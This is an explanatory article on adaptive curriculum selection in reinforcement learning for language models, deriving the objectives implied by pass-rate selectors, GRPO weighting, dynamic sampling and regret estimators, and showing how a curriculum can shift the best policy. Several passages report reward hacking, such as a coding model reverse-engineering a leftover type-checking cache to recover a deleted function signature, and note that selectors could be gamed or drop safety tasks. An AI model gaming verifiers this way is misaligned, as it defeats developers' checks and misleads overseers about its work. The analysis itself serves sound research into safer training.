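# How adaptive curriculum selection can become a hidden optimization pressure, and how to prevent it

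## How a training system chooses its own data

Adaptive curriculum selection means choosing a machine learning model's next training data based on its current performance. Several developers of large language models adopted it in 2025 and 2026, mainly because it saves computing time. It also gives the training system a second way to shape the model, besides the reward, and can change the model in ways nobody chose.

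Reinforcement learning is usually one of the last stages of training. The model receives a task, such as a maths problem or a bug to fix, and makes one complete attempt at it, called a *rollout*. A *verifier*, which is a program or another model, checks the attempt and returns a number, the *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with high reward more likely. Researchers call the model in this role the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a task. Verifiers can be quite simple. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the maths verifier compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. The code verifier runs test cases, and a second language model scores open-ended chat between 0 and 1.

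A verifier checks a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can earn reward without doing what they intended. Doing this through a flaw in the task or the verifier is called *reward hacking*. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, gives the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions because a complexity metric scores small functions well.

### One turn of the loop

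The part of the system that decides which tasks or responses the model trains on, using measurements of the model, is the *selector*. *SCALECUA* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, contains the whole loop:

1. **Pool.** The developers assemble the available tasks. The *base mix* is the proportions in which the system would draw them if nothing adapted.
2. **Rollouts.** The model attempts a batch of tasks, several times each.
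3. **Score.** The selector turns the results into a number for each task. The usual ingredient is the *pass rate*, written p: the fraction of attempts that the verifier accepts. SCALECUA keeps a running average of it.
4. **Sampling weights.** The selector turns scores into chances of drawing each task next. SCALECUA's weights peak at a pass rate of 0.5 and fall away on both sides along a bell curve, with 20% of each batch held back for uniform draws.
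5. **Model update.** The learning algorithm changes the model, and the changed model produces the next rollouts.

In this example, a pool contains three tasks that the base mix would draw equally often, and the model attempts each one eight times. The results below are for one round with SCALECUA's settings, ignoring the smoothing from the running average.

| Task | Pass rate | Eight rollouts | Share under base mix | Share in next round |
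|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 fail | 33% | 15% |
| B | 0.5 | 4 pass, 4 fail | 33% | 70% |
| C | 1 | 8 pass | 33% | 15% |

The model now trains mostly on B. If that raises its pass rate on B to 0.9 while A and C stay where they were, B's share drops to about 47%, and A and C get roughly 26% each. The training data has then changed twice because of what the model did, even though nobody changed the reward or the pool. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes this as an endogenous feedback loop, in which the choice of tasks changes the model, and the changed model changes which tasks look worth choosing.

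A task's measured success rate soon becomes outdated as the model trains. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracks task difficulty across a full training run. Of the tasks that started with success rates from 0.375 to 0.625, only 27% were still in that range at step 1,000. The order of tasks from easy to hard changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between initial and current success rates at that step. A selector that targets tasks with a current success rate of 50% therefore has to keep measuring, while one that only ranks tasks by difficulty can reuse old scores for longer.

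### Why the middle task carries the signal

The preference for B comes largely from the learning algorithm. Many current systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same task and scores each one against the group's average. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives the standard form of this score, the *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

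The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. On task B the rewards are four ones and four zeros, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each passing rollout gets +1 and each failing rollout gets −1. On task A every reward is 0, and on task C every reward is 1. In both cases each reward equals the mean, so the numerator is 0 for every rollout. Some systems, including Olmo 3, don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the advantages on tasks where rewards barely vary. *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that a unanimous group has zero advantage with or without the division, so this change doesn't affect A or C.

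A unanimous group gives no reward gradient, meaning no push on the weights from the reward, even when its responses still need correcting. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that in safety training, if all the responses in a group are unsafe and earn the same reward, the reward does nothing to correct them. Only a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model still acts. In the paper's setup, with 30 prompts and 8 drawn per step, a run of 300 steps visits each prompt about 80 times. The paper suggests that GRPO struggled on this small set because prompts saturated one after another, so the few that still produced mixed results dominated the update. It did not record how many groups had stopped giving a reward gradient. The arithmetic is sound either way, and it implies that GRPO selects among tasks even when the system draws them uniformly.

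The share of prompts that contribute no gradient depends on their pass rates. With pass-or-fail rewards, a prompt with pass rate p gives all eight rollouts in a group the same reward, and so no gradient, with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% at p = 0.5, about 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to 1,023 training prompts and finds that about 516 should contribute a gradient in one pass through the data, while the rest use rollouts without contributing one.

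Generating rollouts takes more compute than training on them. The Olmo 3 developers used about five times as much GPU capacity for generation as for training with their 32-billion-parameter model, and about fourteen times as much with their 7-billion-parameter model. A selector that avoids dead groups therefore reduces waste in the step that uses the most compute.

### Where the idea comes from

Selecting training data by how informative it is for the model is a much older practice than language modelling. In active learning, a model picks the unlabelled examples that a human should label next, typically those where its predictions are least certain. Prioritized replay applies the idea to reinforcement learning. An agent stores its past experience and revisits most often the parts it predicted worst. Unsupervised environment design adapts the tasks themselves, such as the layout of a maze,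 usually to maximize *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the current model's return. Replay is still used outside language modelling. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps a buffer of ranked driving scenarios, discards the lowest-ranked when the buffer overflows, and at each draw either replays from the buffer or samples new scenarios uniformly.

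### Current practice

The simplest selector for language models is a filter. *DAPO* (2025), an open reinforcement learning system, draws more prompts than it needs and discards those the model solves on every attempt or on none, until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. Without the filter, the useful part of each batch would shrink, because the number of fully solved prompts keeps growing during training. Olmo 3 uses a more efficient version of the same filter. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a model with over 100 billion parameters, describes a selector that permanently removes a prompt once its pass rate reaches 1. This selector can't detect whether the model later loses the skill that prompt tested.

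Other systems select tasks to match a target difficulty. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA starts with tasks that have a high pass rate and steadily lowers the target pass rate over the run. When progress stalls, NVIDIA measures the pass rate of every task again, using the best version of the model so far, and builds a new curriculum.

AdaRFT shows how little machinery an adaptive version needs. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, first had a separate model attempt each maths problem 128 times. The percentage of failures became the problem's difficulty score, from 0 to 100, and that score stays fixed. What moves is a target difficulty, which starts at 0. At every step the selector takes the 1,024 problems closest to the target, the model attempts them, and the average reward moves the target:

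new target = old target + 50 × tanh(2 × (average reward − 0.5))

The rule keeps the target within the range of the difficulty scores. If the model solves half the batch, the target doesn't change. If it solves 80%, the target rises by about 27 points, and if it solves 20%, the target falls by the same amount. The rule uses one half because the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is largest at that success rate.

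On a balanced set of problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with AdaRFT reached 41.1% average accuracy over six maths benchmarks after 100 steps. The standard algorithm without the selector reached 37.2%, and it needed 34 extra steps to match AdaRFT's accuracy at step 60. On a set already full of easy problems, the gain was under one percentage point. Part of the time saved comes from starting with easy problems, which have short answers.

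*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested six small models with the rule of picking prompts near 50% predicted success, and the rule helped only two of them. On those two, the choice of prompts was responsible for the gain, because picking at random from the same candidates did no better than plain GRPO.

Commercial developers also select training data. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company's coding model began to solve most of its training problems during the run, so the developers selected and created harder ones as training continued. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it. Once, the model found a leftover type-checking cache and reverse-engineered its format to recover the deleted function's signature. Cursor attributes such reward hacking to the creation of synthetic tasks on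 a large scale.

### Choosing tasks and choosing responses

These selectors all choose tasks, but many pipelines also choose among responses. Before reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 developers had another model answer instruction-following prompts to produce examples to imitate, and kept only the answers that the verifiers accepted. INTELLECT-3 drops a rollout from the update when the isolated machine running the rollout's code fails.

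Task selection and response filtering carry different risks because they act at different points. A task selector changes how often a situation comes up in training, but the reward still determines which responses are reinforced. Even if Task B makes up 70% of the draws, its failing rollouts still get −1. A response filter changes what the model learns to do in a given situation. Training only on accepted answers raises the probability of whatever those answers have in common, intended or not, so the filter effectively acts as a reward. DAPO's filter belongs with the task selectors because, although it checks responses before deciding, it keeps or discards whole groups of them.

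### Hidden optimization pressure

AdaRFT leaves the reward function unchanged, which Shi and colleagues present as an advantage. It is one for engineers, but it also means that you can no longer learn everything the training pushes towards by reading the reward function.

A training system puts *hidden optimization pressure* on a quantity when training systematically increases that quantity and the stated reward does not include it. An increase is systematic if it recurs when the developers repeat the run with different random seeds. To attribute the pressure to the selector, they also need a comparison run with the same pool, reward and amount of training, but with data drawn from the base mix. If a quantity rises reliably more with the selector than without it, the selector is causing the extra increase. A selector that only makes the model reach the same result sooner exerts no hidden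 pressure in this sense. The *implied objective* of a selector is the quantity that training with it actually increases, regardless of what its designers wrote down.

Cursor's previous model shows where such a pressure might arise. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes long rollouts. It also describes a rule that selects harder tasks more often late in training, judging hardness partly by how many turns and thinking tokens the model uses. The rule therefore favours tasks on which the model is long-winded, a possible pressure towards length that someone reading only the reward would miss. The penalty and the selection rule may not conflict, and the report contains no comparison showing whether the rule made the model wordier.

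Data selection leaks reward when it favours some behaviours over others, as a reward would. Response filters do this almost by definition. Whether a task selector does it depends on the score it uses to choose tasks and on what else the favoured tasks have in common.

Another question is whether selection changes a model's safety properties. The pass rate on coding tasks doesn't measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests or reports its own mistakes, yet the selector determines how much the model practices each. A rule like INTELLECT-3's would permanently remove a safety task from the training data once the model always passed it.

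The selection may be open to gaming, because its scores depend on the model's own behaviour. Under AdaRFT's rule, for example, a model that fails more often gets easier problems, whatever the cause of the failures. Some systems also add a second learner. *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to pick the problems, and this network affects the model only through its choices.

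## What each selection score makes the model optimize

When a selector scores tasks only by their pass rate, you can calculate the objective that training optimizes. For most scores in use, that objective differs from the average success rate.

### Learning progress

One option is to favour the tasks on which the model is improving fastest. TSCL (teacher-student curriculum learning) scores a task by the slope of its recent *returns*, a return being the total reward from one attempt:

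learning progress = change in average return / training time between measurements

The score needs only a history of returns, but it is noisy because it compares two uncertain averages. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times now and eight times later, with a pass rate near 0.5. The measured change in pass rate then has a standard error of 0.25, so a real gain of five percentage points would be hard to distinguish from noise. *PACE* (2026), a paper on scoring training environments, similarly criticizes scores that compare two versions of a policy for needing extra rollouts and amplifying the variance.

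*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) compared selection methods on 16 video games with program-generated levels. TSCL significantly narrowed the gap between training and test performance on two games and widened it on others. Prioritized level replay, which scores levels by prediction error, narrowed the gap on seven.

The slope also depends on the selector's earlier choices. The model tends to improve on the tasks it practises, so practice raises a task's slope, and the selector then chooses that task more often. A task may show no progress simply because the selector never chose it.

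### Prediction error

Agents for games and robotics usually learn a *value function* alongside the policy. It predicts the return still to come from the current situation. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, used the errors of this prediction to choose levels. In simplified form, their score is:

score = average over the episode of |estimated actual return − predicted return|

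A level at the edge of the agent's ability should score high because its results keep changing and the predictions lag behind. Prioritized level replay (PLR) ranks the levels seen so far by this score and draws each one with probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). For a fraction ρ of replay draws, it instead picks levels with probability proportional to the time since their last visit, because old scores describe an older policy. The method is still in use, for instance in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

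Sampling by rank can strongly favor the top level. In Jiang's maze experiments, β was 0.1, so a level's chance of being drawn by score fell with the tenth power of its rank. The top level got about 99.9% of the score-based draws and the second got about 0.1%. Nearly all the variety in replay came from the 30% of draws not based on the score (ρ = 0.3).

If a level's outcome depends on chance, the agent's prediction never becomes accurate, so a score based on prediction error stays high however long the agent trains on that level. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) warns that this score can bias long-term training towards high-variance policies.

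### Estimated regret

The 2021 paper introduced a robust version of PLR that replaces prediction error with an estimate of regret and trains on newly generated levels only after the selector has scored them and chosen them for replay. The second change reduces the training data, which supports a guarantee about worst-case regret.

The selector has to estimate regret because the best achievable return is usually unknown. The paper gives two estimates. *Positive value loss* averages the prediction errors after setting the negative ones to zero. This estimate depends on the current policy, which may be far from the best one. *MaxMC* takes the highest return achieved so far on the level and subtracts the value function's prediction.

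Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a close relative of MaxMC that needs no value function, the *max-latest* estimator:

estimated regret = highest return ever achieved on the level − average return of the current policy

A single lucky attempt can inflate this estimate permanently. For example, if the task is to guess a random number from 1 to 20, no policy can succeed more than 5% of the time on average, so a model that guesses has no regret. But after 50 attempts, the model has a 92% chance of having guessed right at least once. The recorded maximum is then 1 and the average is about 0.05, so the estimated regret is about 0.95. The maximum never comes down, so the selector will keep returning to a task that can't teach the model anything. Noise in the reward has the same effect, because taking the maximum of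 many noisy results tends to select results with large upward errors.

The estimator makes the opposite error on tasks the model has never solved. The recorded maximum is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0, even if a better policy would succeed every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw something like this in a maze game where a mouse collects keys to open chests. In the levels that mattered, chests were rare and the agent seldom reached a high return by chance. ACCEL, a selector that also edits its training levels, did worse with max-latest scores than training on random levels. It performed well when the researchers gave it the true maximum return, computed by solving each maze.

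In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two standard estimators, MaxMC and positive value loss. They scored 2,500 levels of a robot navigation simulator, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate but did not correlate with whether the agent solved the level only some of the time. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that it also prioritized levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect the problem is the value function, which has trouble predicting the return because the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

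### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose a simpler score, which they call learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

The score, p(1 − p), depends only on the pass rate p. It is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at both ends. It is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, and can also be read as the chance of a success to learn from, p, times the room left to improve, 1 − p. Earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues showed that, in two simple settings, choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement per step.

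Their algorithm runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of each batch comes from this set and half from new random levels. It then rebuilds the set. The algorithm beat the PLR variants in all four test domains, especially on the levels where each policy did worst.

An oracle that used true regret matched it on single-robot navigation, so regret itself wasn't the problem. True regret on a solvable pass-or-fail level is about 1 − p, and the oracle worked because the researchers gave it only solvable levels. Without that restriction it did badly, because an impossible level has p = 0 and so gets the highest score.

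*Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Kong, Guo and colleagues) reports that the developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning language model, used a similar rule, sampling problems in proportion to 1 − p. In a comparison on maths problems, this rule beat random sampling by only 0.57 percentage points after 110 steps. It often picks problems with a pass rate of 0, which give GRPO no gradient.

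Learnability is low for impossible tasks, but it can be high whether success comes from partial skill or from chance. A coin-flip task has p = 0.5 forever, so it would keep the top score. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit the method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

The measured pass rate of a single problem also fluctuates during training, as Kong and colleagues show. They smooth it by averaging over the problem's history, and their method reached 45.89% average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, against 44.09% for random sampling. *Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs one problem that the model almost always fails with one that it almost always solves. With two training problems per update, the pair beat problems chosen for high variance, raising the chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem within eight tries from 16.8% to 22.2%. However, the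 hard training problem came from AIME 2025. The contest has 30 problems, so that one problem could account for up to 3.3 points of the gain.

### Online difficulty filtering

A filter replaces the graded score with a cutoff. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates 16 rollouts for each prompt and keeps the prompt if its measured pass rate lies within a band, such as 0.2 to 0.8. The method tries new prompts until the batch is full. In the paper's tests, a balanced band beat plain GRPO by an average of 4.2 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, with less than half as many gradient updates.

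The paper also gives a theoretical reason to aim for the middle, which is weaker than it looks. It measures how much there is to learn from a prompt by the distance between the starting policy and the best policy, where the best policy balances reward against a penalty of strength β for drifting from the start. For pass-or-fail rewards the exact distance is:

distance = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

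Bae and colleagues state that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at p = 0.5. That is a good approximation when β is large, but it isn't a lower bound. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the formula gives 12.5, while the exact distance is 4.3. At p = 0.1 the exact distance is 6.7, so by this argument hard prompts are better than middling ones when the penalty is weak. The case for the band therefore depends on the experiments.

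### From a weight to an objective

What does the model optimize when a selector uses one of these scores? Write w(p) for the weight that the selector gives to a task with pass rate p. Take the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which raises the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its reward. On a single task, its expected update is ∇p, the direction in which the pass rate rises fastest. Over the whole pool, the expected update is proportional to:

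Σ w(pᵢ) ∇pᵢ

Now let F be the integral of w, so that F′(p) = w(p). By the chain rule, ∇F(pᵢ) = w(pᵢ) ∇pᵢ, and the sum becomes:

Σ w(pᵢ) ∇pᵢ = ∇ Σ F(pᵢ)

Training optimizes the sum of F(p) over the pool. Uniform sampling has w = 1 and F = p, so the objective is ordinary average success. Sampling in proportion to learnability has w = p(1 − p), so F = p²/2 − p³/3.

| Pass rate p | Weight p(1 − p) | F(p) | F(p) as a share of its maximum |
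|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0047 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0833 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1620 | 97% |

Under learnability weighting, one extra percentage point of pass rate at p = 0.5 counts 2.8 times as much as a point at 0.1 or 0.9. Raising a task's pass rate from 0.9 to 1 adds less than 0.005 to the implied objective F, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.049. Suppose a change to the model lifts one task from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers five others from 1 to 0.9. The total of the pass rates falls by 0.3, which would be a loss under uniform training, but F rises by 0.026, so learnability-weighted training favors the change.

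When tasks are selected with weight w(p) = p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a task, the slope of the implied objective is w(p). Because that slope is never negative, this kind of selection can leave a task with little or no weight in the update, but it doesn't reward failure. The objective would be the weighted success rate, Σ p × p(1 − p), only if the learning algorithm also took the gradient of the weights, which these systems don't do. The slope of p²(1 − p) turns negative above p = 2/3, so the model would then gain by failing more often on tasks it mostly solves.

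Real selectors divide the weights by their total to get probabilities. At any given moment the total is the same for every task, so dividing by it changes the length of the step but not its direction. Noise in the measured pass rate also does less harm here than you might expect. If the selector estimates p from n earlier attempts, its estimate of p(1 − p) is on average (n − 1)/n times the true value for every task. Noise does more harm in selectors that keep only the top-ranked tasks, because they pick out tasks whose estimates happen to be too high.

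The max-latest estimator fits the same scheme on pass-or-fail tasks. The estimate is 1 − p if the model has ever solved the task and 0 if it hasn't. If the pass rate has been steady over n past attempts, the average weight is:

w(p) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With one past attempt, this is exactly p(1 − p). As the number of past attempts grows, it approaches 1 − p, for which F = p − p²/2. Under the same formula, the selector therefore starts out optimizing for learnability and drifts towards favouring the hardest tasks that the model has ever solved.

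Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, apply the same kind of argument to weights inside the learning algorithm. They doubt that the choice of F matters much, because if a model can learn to solve every question, every increasing F is maximized when all pass rates are 1. They add that the choice may still affect the path training takes. Training runs stop long before every pass rate reaches 1, and tasks can compete for the model's capacity, so this path often determines the model that developers get.

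### GRPO's own weighting

GRPO already weights tasks by difficulty when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rarer result in a group gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. Pang and colleagues report that if one rollout in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven pass, each gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65.

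In an idealized version with very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the expected update on each task by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight favours tasks with p near 0 or 1, the opposite of learnability. Its integral is 2 arcsin(√p), which Davis and Recht identify as GRPO's implied objective. When a selector samples by p(1 − p) and GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the combined weight is √(p(1 − p)), which favours tasks with p near 1/2 less strongly than the selector's formula alone would.

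Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for small groups, which are what training uses in practice. With eight rollouts, a task at p = 0.1 gets 1.25 times the weight of a task at p = 0.5, instead of 1.67 times in the ideal case. The formula also covers filters based on the group's own number of correct answers, such as a difficulty band. The table gives each weight relative to its value at p = 0.5.

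| Selection rule | Learning algorithm | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Implied objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Plain policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | p |
| p(1 − p) | Plain policy gradient | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | p²/2 − p³/3 |
| 1 − p | Plain policy gradient | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | p − p²/2 |
| Uniform | GRPO, very large groups | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 arcsin(√p) |
| Uniform | GRPO, groups of eight | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | a polynomial in p |
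| p(1 − p) | GRPO, very large groups | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | (arcsin(√p) − (1 − 2p)√(p(1 − p)))/4 |
| Band from 0.2 to 0.8 | GRPO, groups of eight | 0.52 | 1 | 0.52 | a polynomial in p |

The band reverses GRPO's weighting by discarding groups with one or seven correct answers out of eight, which have the largest individual advantages. Systems that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as Olmo 3, optimize the average success rate when they sample uniformly.

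These results describe the expected gradient at the moment of sampling. Optimizers rescale gradients, and most GRPO variants limit how far one batch can move the policy, so a real run follows the implied objective only approximately.

### Why dynamic sampling keeps the direction

*DAPO*'s filter, called dynamic sampling, resembles a difficulty band with the widest possible limits, since it replaces only the unanimous groups. Those groups had no reward gradient, so dropping them affects the objective quite differently from using a narrower band.

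Let g be the reward gradient from one randomly drawn prompt and its group of rollouts. If the group is unanimous, g is zero. The average of g over the mixed groups is therefore the average over all groups, divided by the fraction that are mixed:

E[g | mixed] = E[g] / P(mixed)

P(mixed) is a single number for the whole pool, so the filter makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. In the earlier example with tasks at pass rates 0, 0.5 and 1, about a third of the groups are mixed, so dynamic sampling would make the expected update about three times as large, still in the direction of solving task B.

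In *DAPO*'s experiments, adding dynamic sampling raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths contest from 42% to 50%, the biggest single gain among the paper's techniques. The derivation implies that this gain came from larger and less noisy updates. But Kong and colleagues found that dynamic sampling was 2.33 times slower than their own method, because it generates many rollouts and then discards them.

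Two papers appear to contradict the derivation. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that *DAPO*'s filter biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. The filter does increase the share of these problems in each batch, but it doesn't create the bias, because plain GRPO also learns nothing from the groups the filter drops. *Reinforce-Ada* deliberately changes the balance between tasks by allocating more rollouts to hard prompts.

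*Learning from Hard Prompts* proves that dynamic sampling amplifies right and wrong answers unequally. For a prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the average penalty on a wrong answer grows by a factor of 1.92, while the average reward for a right answer hardly changes. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid wrong answers instead of learning from the rare right ones. The theorem is correct, but it leaves out that dynamic sampling also changes the share of each kind of answer. Right answers go from 10% of the rollouts to 17.6%, and wrong ones from 90% to 82.4%. When each share is multiplied by its average advantage, the contributions of right and wrong answers both grow by a factor of 1.76, so the balance between them is unchanged.

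The paper's remedy doubles the advantage of right answers on prompts with a measured pass rate below 0.5. It beat the other GRPO variants by about five percentage points on average. By Davis and Recht's formula, the remedy multiplies the weight of the hardest tasks by up to two, so the improvement probably comes from a new implied objective rather than from fixing a flaw in dynamic sampling.

Dynamic sampling does remove any other training signal that the dropped groups carried. For example, *DAPO*'s reward includes a penalty for very long answers, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its full size at 20,480, but the filter checks only correctness. If all 16 answers to a prompt are correct and some are far too long, their rewards differ and the group would teach the model to be briefer, but the filter drops it. The length penalty therefore acts only on problems that the model sometimes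 gets right and sometimes wrong. Combining this filter with GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference model would likewise remove that penalty from every group where the model always passes.

### Small changes that turn the update

The result for dynamic sampling depends on two details of the filter. It keeps or drops each group based on that group's own results, and it replaces a dropped prompt with a fresh draw from the pool.

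*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes dynamic sampling differently, as generating more answers to the same prompt until at least one passes and one fails. This takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers, which is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.99. Staying with the same prompt also changes the objective. If a system redraws whole groups of eight until one contains both a pass and a fail, it divides the expected update on each task by that task's chance of producing such a mixed group. This makes the expected update 1.76 times as large at p = 0.1, but less than 1% larger at p = 0.5.

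Skipping tasks because of old results shifts the update in the opposite direction, toward tasks with pass rates near 0.5. Suppose a selector saves rollouts by skipping any task whose previous group of eight was unanimous. A task with a true pass rate of 0.9 produces such a group 43% of the time by chance. The next group might well have been mixed, so the selector is discarding real gradient. If the pass rate p hasn't changed since the last visit, the selector in effect multiplies the task's weight by 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.57 at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.99.

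INTELLECT-3 permanently removes solved prompts, which is a stronger version of the same thing. With groups of eight, it could remove a task at p = 0.9 on the first visit, and the model would get no more practice on a task it still fails a tenth of the time. When a task's pass rate changes between visits, its weight depends on an earlier version of the model. The objective then shifts as the old measurements change, so no fixed F describes the whole run.

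### When there is no objective

The derivation requires each task's weight to depend only on that task's pass rate, apart from a common scaling factor. Several selectors don't meet this condition. Learning progress depends on the training history, and PLR's ranks depend on the scores of other levels. McKenzie and colleagues grouped related prompts in a tree and let results on one prompt affect how often the selector draws its neighbours.

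The condition also fails if the selector looks at a second behaviour. Suppose there are two coding tasks with pass rates p₁ and p₂, and let s be the share of safety tests that the model passes. The selector gives the first task a weight of s and the second a weight of 1 − s. The expected update is then:

s ∇p₁ + (1 − s) ∇p₂

If the three quantities can vary independently, no objective has this gradient. To see why, assume that one exists and take the model around a loop:

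1. With s at 0.9, p₁ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The objective must rise by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
2. s falls to 0.1 while the pass rates stay the same. The objective doesn't change, because the update contains no term for s.
3. p₁ falls back to 0.4. The objective drops by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.
4. s returns to 0.9, again at no cost.

The model is back where it started, but the objective is 0.16 higher, which is impossible for a quantity that depends only on the model's current state. Rescaling the steps doesn't fix this example either. Training under such a selector still changes the model, and it may change s as a side effect, since the two tasks and the safety tests all use the same weights. But no single quantity has to keep rising, so developers can't predict from the selector's formula where training will lead.

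## When the training mix no longer matches deployment

If two tasks look identical but need opposite actions, no model, however capable, can solve both. The model has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on how often each task comes up. A selector changes those frequencies, so it can change which policy is best, and further training on the same mix won't undo the change. Davis and Recht doubted that the choice of objective matters much, because a capable enough model could learn to solve every task, but their reasoning doesn't apply to tasks that conflict in this way.

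In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues named this problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*, a mismatch between training and deployment conditions that the selector creates. In their example of a self-driving car, ice is rare on real roads but hard to spot, so a selector that looks for difficult levels may show the car a lot of it. The car could then learn to drive slowly in all weather. Jiang later described avoiding this shift as an alignment problem.

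### When over-sampling changes the best policy

Suppose that driving slowly earns 0.7 on any road, while driving fast earns 1 on a dry road and −3 on ice. If a share q of roads is icy, driving fast earns on average:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−3) = 1 − 4q

With 5% ice at deployment, driving fast earns 0.8 and is the better policy. With 50% ice in the curriculum, it earns −1, so a car that learns the curriculum perfectly drives slowly everywhere. At deployment that car earns 0.7 when it could have earned 0.8. Any curriculum with more than 7.5% ice would have the same effect, because the two policies break even at that point.

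If the car can detect the ice, the same curriculum does no harm, because the best policy is to drive fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones whatever the value of q. That policy earns 0.985 at deployment.

To state the condition in symbols, let θ be the condition that may be hidden (ice or no ice) and τ the history of everything the model has observed and done so far. The value of a policy π at deployment is:

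V_deploy(π | τ) = Σ_θ P_deploy(θ | τ) × V(π | τ, θ)

The last term is the return the policy can expect if the condition is θ, which is the same in training and at deployment. The selector affects only the probability in front of it. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P(θ) × P(τ | θ), and the selector changes P(θ). The shift is harmful if, for some history τ:

argmax_π V_train(π | τ) ≠ argmax_π V_deploy(π | τ)

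If the history reveals the condition, P(θ | τ) is 1 for the true condition under both the training and deployment mixes, so both sides of the comparison agree. The curriculum must still include that condition, since the model can't learn from a condition it never sees in training. Most maths problems are safe in this sense because the model can read the whole problem. Extra geometry in the curriculum doesn't change the right answer to an algebra question.

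Giving the car a partial clue about ice can make a mismatched curriculum more harmful. Suppose the car has a frost sensor that lights up on 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. At deployment, the chance of ice is only about 1% when the sensor is dark, so the car should drive fast. When the sensor is lit, the chance is about 30%, so it should slow down. This policy gets an average reward of 0.92. Under the curriculum with 50% ice, the chance of ice is still 18% when the sensor is dark, and the best policy is to drive slowly regardless of the sensor. The car therefore learns to ignore a useful clue, and the curriculum lowers its reward at deployment by 0.22, compared with 0.10 without the sensor.

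### Which scores shift the mix

The formulas for implied objectives show which selectors cause this problem in a simple case. Take a pool of pass-or-fail tasks that all look the same to the model. The correct answer is A for a share c of them and B for the rest. If the model answers A with probability a, its pass rate is a on the first group and 1 − a on the second.

Uniform sampling gives an expected update of (2c − 1)∇a, which pushes the model towards the more common answer. Learnability, p(1 − p), has the same value for both groups, so it multiplies this update by a(1 − a) and leaves the direction alone. Any weight that treats p and 1 − p alike has this property. Sampling in proportion to 1 − p doesn't. Its expected update is:

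c(1 − a)∇a − (1 − c)a∇a = (c − a)∇a

Training then stops at a = c. If 90% of the tasks need answer A, a model trained with uniform sampling learns to always give A and is right 90% of the time. With the selector that favours failures, it learns to give A only 90% of the time and is right 82% of the time. As the model moves towards the common answer, it fails more of the rare tasks, so the selector draws them more often.

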